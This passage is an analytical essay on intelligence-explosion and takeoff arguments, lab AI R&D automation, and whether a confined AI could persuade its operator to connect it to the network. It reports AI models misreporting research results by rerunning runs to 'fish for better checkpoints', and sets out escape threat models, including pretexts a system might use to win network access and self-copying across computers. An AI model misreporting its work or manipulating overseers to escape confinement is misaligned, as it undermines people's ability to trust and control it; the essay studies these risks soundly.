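Fodor's argument is stronger for new technologies that need physical prototypes, which take time to build and test. Research on AI software has fewer such delays because most of its experiments are computer runs. These also take time, especially on a single machine that has to use the same processors to think and to test its ideas.

Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. He expects some such bottleneck to remain, whether in the algorithms themselves or in mining, energy and construction.

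*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that capability can become infinite at a definite date only if all the rounds of improvement together take a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. Any fixed minimum delay in each round, even one second, therefore rules out a true singularity. The size of each gain matters less than one might think. In one example, the gains grow extraordinarily quickly, but there is no singularity because the rounds don't shorten fast enough. In another, each gain is smaller than the last, but the rounds shorten just quickly enough and capability still becomes infinite.

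But a takeoff doesn't need to reach infinity. In Yudkowsky's series, the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With a fixed wait added to every round, the series would no longer reach infinity in a finite time, but the doublings would continue.

| Fixed wait in each round | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | About a day |
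| One week | 3 years 2 months | 10 weeks |
| One month | 3 years 10 months | 10 months |
| One year | 13 years | 10 years |

If each wait lasts a year, the result looks like More's surge, but if each lasts a week, it is still explosive by ordinary standards. Waiting is therefore a strong objection to a takeoff of minutes, which would need every wait to last seconds, but a weak one to a takeoff of a few years.

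Thorstad's arithmetic has a similar limit. A tenfold speedup, if it lasted, would fit a decade of research into a year. The share of work that machines can't do may also shrink. If machines learned to do 99.9 percent of the work instead of 90 percent, the ceiling on the speedup would rise from tenfold to a thousandfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this shrinkage in its condition for an explosion. In its model, sustained growth in research capacity is limited by whichever is slower, the growth of effective compute or the disappearance of tasks that only humans can do. A bottleneck can therefore stop the explosion, but only if the last human tasks disappear too slowly.

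### How much evidence should we ask for?

Thorstad thinks advocates of the explosion need very good evidence because they predict such unusual growth. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years. The usual models of an explosion require growth rates to keep rising until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But many things grow explosively for a while and then level off, as world population did in the twentieth century. Under a well-known 1960 model, population would become infinite on November 13, 2026.

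Thorstad finds that the leading defenses fall far short of this standard. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggested that Alan Turing's advantage in design ability over an average human was fairly small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer where the average human would have designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns would hold up through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

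Chalmers could limit his claim to design ability. But then Turing's machines would support it only if they had some design ability of their own, and it isn't clear that they had any. Thorstad has the stronger argument here. Programs that write software are better evidence for Chalmers than Turing's machines, but they don't show that the improvements will stay as large from one generation to the next.

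Thorstad finds some of the developments Bostrom cites as reasons for low recalcitrance plausible. Programmers could probably improve the first brain emulation quickly, and an AI would benefit from more hardware or a bigger library. But he doesn't see why any of this would produce superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it "has only taken us so far". When Bostrom appeals to a missing insight, or to a general reasoner that suddenly overtakes specialized techniques, Thorstad thinks he is restating the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

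In Bostrom's scenario, none of these gains has to produce superintelligence by itself. Together they only have to get the system past the crossover. That is a fair reply to the objection about the library, but the evidence is still missing because Bostrom never says how large the gains would be.

In 2022 Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the 2024 journal version of the paper, he called them "undersupported", which fits his arguments better. He shows that the advocates haven't made a good case for the assumptions, which could still be true.

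Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author answer these criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth could occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* agrees more with the sceptics and calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but still finds it credible that AI could quickly improve itself enough to matter for safety.

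Thorstad recommends a very low credence in the hypothesis until better evidence appears. AI researchers are less dismissive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a survey in which the median researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence. Researchers' answers to such questions have been fairly stable over the years, which could mean that they have good reasons for them or that nobody has learned much.

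### Can one project outrun the world?

When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, Hanson wrote that it barely mentioned his main objection. He could believe that machines would one day be better than people at nearly every mental task, but he couldn't believe in what he called a local explosion. In that scenario, a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources starts out weaker than one person with ordinary tools and can take over the world a few weeks later.

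Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of well-made modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He compares the idea of a lone superintelligence to a guess about industry made in the year 1000. Someone who knew only that industry was coming and involved iron and coal might have imagined a blacksmith forging himself an industry and waving it about in the town square.

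The rest of the world is also trying to innovate as fast as it can, and better tools for writing software would help outsiders nearly as much as they would help the project. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for more research.

Bostrom's best answer is that the outside world has more researchers, but most of them aren't working on this particular system. Brian Tomasik replies to this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, took about 15 people roughly four years to build, using tools that millions of others had developed. A system that could take over the world would be a far bigger leap. The comparison is rough, but it shows how much a small team relies on other people's work, and an isolated machine would get no new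 work from outside.

Parts of Hanson's argument have aged badly. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which already looks much too slow. Large language models also got better at many tasks through one general training method, so progress depended more on a single method than he expected. His doubts about the lone project have held up better, since those models needed huge amounts of hardware and text written by millions of people. Hanson allows one exception, brain emulation, where the first working version could bring a sudden gain because an almost-working one isn't very useful.

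Katja Grace, who ran the 2014 reading group on the book, questioned Bostrom's claim about effort. She agreed that more people would work on AI once it looked promising. But effort on promising projects rises all the time, and those projects don't grow to rival the rest of the world. She asked how much Bostrom expected effort to grow and where he placed the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, because at least one of the two would have to be unusual. AI projects do differ from ordinary ones in that their product can help with the work. That might make AI different after the crossover, but it doesn't explain why a small project would get there before a large one, and the book doesn't give the numbers Grace asked for.

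She and Tomasik also asked why a machine that could read at superhuman speed wouldn't have read the internet already. Tomasik pointed out that an AI with a ten-year-old's reading ability would probably come after one with a six-year-old's, whose owners would already have had it read the same text. Language models have since proved them right. Fodor similarly argued that developers would not leave useful hardware idle until the last moment.

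Tomasik doubts that self-improvement is a special turning point. People are much smarter than the AI they are improving, and it is usually easier to improve something dumber than yourself. An AI that has to improve itself loses that advantage. So if anything, he says, AI should be "exploding" now.

This argument is clever, but it compares only the designers' intelligence, not their number or speed. Tomasik more or less admits this when he calls the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid takeoff. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, and with enough hardware it could make more copies of itself. He still objects that these advantages wouldn't belong to one project. Any rich group close to the frontier could use them too, and people would have almost-human AI to help them respond. Automatic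 circuit breakers already did something like this in the "flash crash" of 2010, when they stopped a spiral of trades too fast for humans to follow.

For these reasons Tomasik expects what he calls a soft takeoff, in which AI transforms society as a whole and no single system gets far ahead of the others. He still thinks an escaped AI could be dangerous. Even without an intelligence explosion, he says, a machine no smarter than a person could perhaps seize the systems people depend on just by copying itself from computer to computer online. He finds this more plausible than a rapidly self-improving superintelligence.

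## The view that takeoff happens inside large AI laboratories

On the laboratory view, takeoff happens inside the leading AI companies over months or years, as AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. These companies have much more than the tiny fraction of the world's resources held by the kind of project that Hanson doubted could get ahead of everyone else. They run data centers full of specialized chips, employ thousands of people and already use their own models to help build the next ones.

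Takeoff inside a laboratory does not require anyone to release the AI, because the operator wants it to do research and gives it the compute. Even an AI that was very bad at persuasion could take part.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out the view in detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This is less demanding than Bostrom's takeoff, because a company that used AI to do three years of research in six months would meet the definition even if its best model were still far from superintelligence.

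They estimate that once AI can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. That would answer Grace's question about how a single project's effort could grow so much, because the project would start large and would produce more researchers.

### The software feedback loop

AI can improve through better hardware or better software, which here includes algorithms, training data, code and research methods. Chan and colleagues focus on software because making new chips usually means waiting years for factories, while a company can use an improved model for research almost at once. AI systems doing research find an improvement, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and these find the next improvement. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson,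 Hadshar and MacAskill treat this as the classic example of the three feedback loops that could drive an explosion.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative effort makes the software four times as good.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays the same, and the number of AI researchers rises in step with the quality of the software. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

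1. To double the software, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.
2. The previous doubling also doubled the workforce, which halves the time that any given amount of effort takes.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.707 times as long as the last. With a first doubling of 6 months, the next ones take 4.2 months, 3 months and so on, and the total time converges to 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20.5 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 percent longer than the last, so the software keeps improving but more and more slowly.

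| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Thousandfold gain | Limit of the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years | None |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | None |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years 2 months | 4 years 7 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months | 20.5 months |

In all four rows, the first doubling takes 6 months. Modest differences in r can make the difference between a takeoff of under two years and one of more than a decade. As in Bostrom's Box 4, it would not be obvious from the first few doublings which row we were in. r has an advantage over recalcitrance because people can try to measure it.

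Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on AI progress to estimate r in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

That calculation depends on a short first doubling. In the simple model with a first doubling of 6 months, the tenfold speedup takes 19 months if r is 1.9 but more than four years if r is 1.2. To reach it in 18 months at the lower value, the first doubling could take no longer than just over two months. Full automation might make it that short, since the workforce would suddenly be enormous. But the estimates of r come from research done by humans, and r could fall as the easier improvements run out,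 which would end the acceleration if r no longer exceeded 1.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a different objection, that models of this type track efficiency but not intelligence. A thousandfold gain gives the company a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability, so the paper suggests calling it a "labour explosion". This picture probably understates what would happen, because the researchers could also work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more useful. Still, the 20 months in the table's last row are not a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive.

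The paper also shows that the sharp divide at r = 1 comes partly from the choice of formula. If capability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A × log A

then growth is faster than exponential, yet A never becomes infinite at any date. Instead, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. A real explosion could follow a law like this one, which would make it very fast without the vertical ending that the simple model has whenever r is above 1.

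### What if research runs short of compute?

The same chips have to run both the AI researchers and their experiments, so a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when this would stop the feedback loop. They describe the improvement of algorithms like this:

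dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labor, both human and AI. F combines compute and labor into a single amount of research effort. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, again allows for duplicated work, and θ is a constant.

The argument depends on φ and another number, σ, inside F. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Each further percentage improvement gets easier as the algorithms get better if φ is above 1, and harder if it is below 1. The number σ describes how well labor substitutes for compute. Extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

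With the hardware fixed and AI able to replace human researchers completely, the algorithms improve explosively under these conditions:

| Substitution between labor and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Here γ is the weight of compute in research. The condition for σ above 1 is the same as r > 1 in the simple model, where r = λ / (1 − φ) when φ is below 1. The condition for σ below 1 is far harder to meet. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, the loop probably does not cause an explosion.

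But these conditions describe what happens eventually, and σ can be below 1 without stopping much in the meantime. Suppose that compute and labor have equal weight, and that labor grows a millionfold while compute stays the same. Research effort then grows as follows:

| σ | Growth in research effort | Most it could ever grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 88-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | No limit |
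| 2 | 250,000-fold | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, the objection is very strong, since a million times as many researchers would get only twice as much done. If σ is 0.9, there is no explosion in the mathematical sense, but the same increase in researchers still raises research effort 88-fold, which could be enough for a takeoff lasting a few years. The objection therefore holds only if σ is well below 1.

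Whitfill and Wu used records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily companies can substitute compute for labor. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so the companies should have used a lot more compute per employee if they could substitute easily, and about the same amount if they couldn't. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labor and compute good substitutes.

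They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as those models grow. The estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless they could also run more experiments.

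So the same 27 data points support an explosion or rule it out, depending on how one counts compute. Both estimates are hard to trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first uses better data, but much of the pattern comes from companies scaling up their training runs, which they may have done for other reasons.

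One reply to the objection is that more labor can get more out of each experiment. Researchers with time to spare can design tests more carefully and run only the promising ones. They can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not affect whether an explosion occurs. It would matter if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, because they could then run a growing number of useful experiments on the same chips.

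Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models. The companies could help settle this by disclosing how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. This is less of a problem in coding and mathematics, where a model can make its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research has a similar advantage, because an AI can change a program, run it and see whether it got faster. Feedback is slower in biology, so an AI that advanced quickly in software might take longer to become superhuman at everything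 else.

### Forecasts of months and years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for rapid growth without relying on a particular value of r. They extrapolate two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent.

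The consequences are small while AI does little of the world's research, but they become enormous once it does half. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their combined effort would be about 13 times as large by the end. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

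Their forecast assumes that both trends continue past the point where AI matches human researchers. It also includes new data centers, so it is broader than a software explosion on existing chips. It concerns technology in general, which could make a century of progress in a decade whether the takeoff lasted one year or eight.

Forethought has also modeled the software loop directly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses simulations that draw uncertain quantities at random, including how far software could improve before reaching its limits. The estimates of those limits came from interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than a brain AI could become. In reply to a comment, the author agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider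 range should also make it more likely that the improvements run out early.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more specific estimate of 1.5 years for takeoff at full speed, as the economist Li Gan reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The group's takeoff period begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan describes the 1.5-year figure as a judgment from a worked example and uses it only as an illustration.

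A takeoff of 18 months is moderate in Bostrom's classification, but AI Futures and Bostrom measure takeoff between different points. The AI Futures measure may start earlier, because an AI can automate coding before it matches people at everything else. It also ends earlier, because dominating individual experts takes less capability than vastly exceeding all of humanity combined.

Gan's model shows what those 18 months could look like if compute doubles every six months and the final AI does research ten times as fast as the first one on the same compute. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. A rival following the same path six months later would be less than a third of the way along when the leader finished. This bears on Hanson's doubts about a local explosion, because a lead that looks small at the start can become large near the end. According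 to Gan, the AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next one.

The developers would also have some control over the pace. In Gan's model, three competing companies finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. These numbers depend on many assumptions, including a high risk of catastrophe. But a company could slow any takeoff that runs on its own chips by assigning those chips to something else.

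In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project forecast fully automated coding about three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it expected partial automation to speed up research less. This revision pushes back the expected start of the takeoff. Evidence from inside AI companies now gives some idea of how large the early speedup is.

### How much AI research AI does now

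By the companies' own figures, AI is taking over much of their work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The second figure is more informative, because a person can still make all the important decisions about code that AI writes.

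Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

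Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

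This is the best evidence so far for the first part of the loop, in which AI helps people build better AI sooner. It is weaker evidence about r, because a doubling of the pace could be the start of an explosion or a single boost that levels off once AI has taken over the tasks it is good at. Telling these apart would require seeing whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve.

AI systems have done worse in tests of whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a model. Their methods were compared with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither AI had seen. Fable 5's method achieved none of the human technique's gains.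 Sol's achieved 15 percent of them, after an adjustment for how much it slowed down training.

Both AIs wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People have to check work they can't trust, which adds human time to the feedback loop.

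Newer models that had probably seen the published technique during training did better but still fell short of it. One was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When it came out in September 2026, Latent Space reported that Pachocki called it the automated research intern he had wanted. His description is compatible with that result, because an intern can be very useful to a researcher who picks the problem and checks the results, even if the intern could not run the project.

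Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, drafting short articles and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent against the standard Epoch expects of people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

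These are weaknesses in choosing what to work on and recognizing what matters, which AI would have to do itself in a loop without human researchers. The results may understate how useful AI is at a company like Anthropic, because building AI models offers more tasks that a computer can score automatically than Epoch's work does. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

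Outsiders may have trouble following what happens next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing, because it uses its newest models internally first.

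## Whether a system could talk an operator into granting network access

Large AI companies give their models plenty of compute because they want research out of them. In the single-computer scenario, the operator has deliberately kept the system offline, so the system has to persuade the operator to connect it. The order of events is again a problem, because a system that still needs more compute may be too weak to manipulate a careful operator. By the time it could manipulate almost anyone, it may already be superintelligent.

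### Persuasion before or after the growth

In chapter 6, Bostrom lists six "superpowers", including social manipulation, hacking and the ability to amplify one's own intelligence. A system that could amplify its intelligence could use that ability to develop the other five. A confined AI that was bad at persuading people could therefore keep rewriting itself until it was persuasive, and only then try to win over its operator.

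According to *Superintelligence 8*, the 2014 reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Persuading one engineer to plug in a cable takes much less skill. A system could fall in between, persuading better than nearly all people without being generally superior to them. Bostrom was unsure how much such lopsided systems would matter. He suspected that building a machine with even one superpower would be as hard as building general intelligence.

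Language models have made a milder version of the intermediate case look ordinary. Because they learn from text that people wrote, they can argue and reassure long before they can run a research project on their own. The models that beat champion debaters in the experiments described below are older than the ones that failed to meet Epoch AI's employee standard on any task in November 2026. Strong persuasion has therefore arrived before full self-improvement, the reverse of Bostrom's order. A system can be very persuasive without being superintelligent, but it may still fail to persuade an operator whose job is to refuse.

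Bostrom also discusses a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI needs a stranger to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. He says that finding a gullible person online and talking them into following simple instructions takes only human intelligence, and that it happens every day. But a swindler online can choose from many possible victims. If one person in a thousand would fall for a certain story, a swindler who sends it to 5,000 strangers has a better than 99 percent chance of fooling at least one, while a confined system that tells it to its three operators has about a 0.3 percent chance. The system could try a different story the next day, though operators who have already heard several are likely to get suspicious.

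### Does more intelligence bring more power over people?

Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, disputes the premise of Bostrom's answer in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the book. He thinks Bostrom assumes that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence is that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans dominant. Davis points out that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to us as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse, but that doesn't let it outwit mice. Davis also argues that running a mind faster only saves time, since a slower machine could do the same things given more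 time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI accuses Davis of overstating Bostrom's claims, since an AI need not be all-powerful to have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees. MIRI also says that saving time is exactly the advantage that worries Bostrom, and that a millionfold speedup, like the one Yudkowsky considered, would be a far bigger gap than that between an elephant and a mouse.

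MIRI's argument is stronger than Davis's when applied to science and engineering. Speed helps less in a conversation, though, because the operator still reads and types at a human pace. If the operator took a minute to answer, the fast system would have the equivalent of almost two years to plan its next message, but it would learn nothing new about the operator in the meantime. How much this planning helps depends on how much more persuasive the best possible message is than a good one, and neither Davis nor MIRI offers evidence about that.

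Davis also argues that a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, because anything that came across as amoral would be at a great disadvantage. He finds this reassuring, since he can't see why it would be hard to make a system follow a morality it already understands. MIRI replies that one can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. Successful swindlers show that this is right, but the system would still need the understanding Davis describes. A program that had to teach itself persuasion on an isolated machine could practise only on its own operators, whereas a language model already has a great deal of human conversation in its training data.

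### What the persuasion experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with a model. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people's ratings by 11.8 points out of 100 compared with a control group. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between a third and a half of the immediate effect remained a month later.

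Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training compute associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a model with a thousand times the compute would gain less than five points, too little to make a good persuader irresistible. A trend in ordinary models can't rule out a new kind of ability in a superintelligent one, but it does suggest that growth alone wouldn't necessarily make the system irresistibly persuasive in the growth-first version of the scenario.

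Training aimed at persuasion helped a small model more than extra size would have. The researchers built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would shift a person's opinion most. With its help, a version of Meta's Llama small enough for a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. But the model picking the replies was also a version of GPT-4o and would not have fitted on the laptop, which weakens the case that an AI on a single machine could make the same gain.

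Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. That counts against the idea that a clever system would find each operator's particular weakness. But the models had only a short statement of the person's views and a few demographic facts, while an operator might talk to the same system every day for months.

Those participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. By contrast, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers. They recruited 1,242 people and had most of them take a ten-question quiz. Some quiz takers worked alone. Others chatted with a human who earned money by steering them toward a particular answer, or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the same task. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for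 the right or wrong answer on each question, and the quiz takers knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for paid human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, these rates fell to 45.7 and 35.4 percent. Many of the people who chose the wrong answer would have done so anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the effect. People working alone answered 70.2 percent of questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 15 points, to 55.1 percent, when Claude argued for wrong answers, and by about 8 points when humans did. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the overall difference between the model and human persuaders was not statistically significant.

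Such mixed results were common. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies in which models matched or beat human communicators and others in which they did worse, and attributes much of the variation to context. Few earlier comparisons included people who persuade for a living or in competitions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second attempt after eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see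 what it would have written in their place. The numbers below are differences, in points out of 100, from a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they produced | How much further AI shifted opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
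| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasive effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

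This partly supports MIRI's view, since speed did increase persuasion. But the operator's reading speed limits the effect. An adult needs more than a minute to read 294 words, so a machine that wrote a million times faster could not get many more claims into the same quarter of an hour. An operator could also easily remove the advantage by limiting the system to short, slow messages. The system would then be about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater, and letting it argue with a tired engineer every night would still be risky.

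### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

Shifting a stranger's view of a policy by 12 points is very different from getting a responsible person to break a rule. A survey participant loses nothing by agreeing, while the operator may lose a job, knows that the system might be trying to get out, and can end the conversation or ask a colleague. We can also infer little from an average shift about how many people would break a rule. An operator who starts out almost certain that connecting the machine is a bad idea would still be against it after a 12-point shift.

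In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action. After a chat, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. The AI can therefore get people to act as well as agree. But giving part of a small bonus to a famous charity doesn't require courage or breaking a rule, and the researchers say the result may differ when more is at stake.

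The quiz comes closer to the operator's position, because the quiz takers had a reason to resist and a warning that the advice might be bad. Most of them did resist when Claude argued for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also found that later compliance with Claude was about 60 percent, instead of 73, after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. A confined system that tried a bad argument early might therefore make its later ones less effective, which weakens the common assumption that it could keep trying until something worked.

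Other differences favour the system. In both Hackenburg studies the participants were talking to a stranger, whereas an operator may have worked with the system for months and found it reliable. The effects in the 2026 experiments on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. That matters a lot in an election but hardly matters here, since the operator has to stay convinced only long enough to make the connection. The system also needn't argue openly for its release. It could say that a job will fail without a software update, or that a customer is waiting for data that exists only online. The operator would then be making an exception for an ordinary reason, as people often do at work.

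Yudkowsky and others have also role-played the confined AI, and some of the people playing the gatekeeper agreed to let it out, but none of them had a real AI to release. Nobody has published a randomised study in which trained staff had a standing order to keep a system offline and faced a real penalty for disobeying. So far, the experiments support the claim that a system well short of superintelligence could persuade some operators some of the time, but not that it could persuade any operator.

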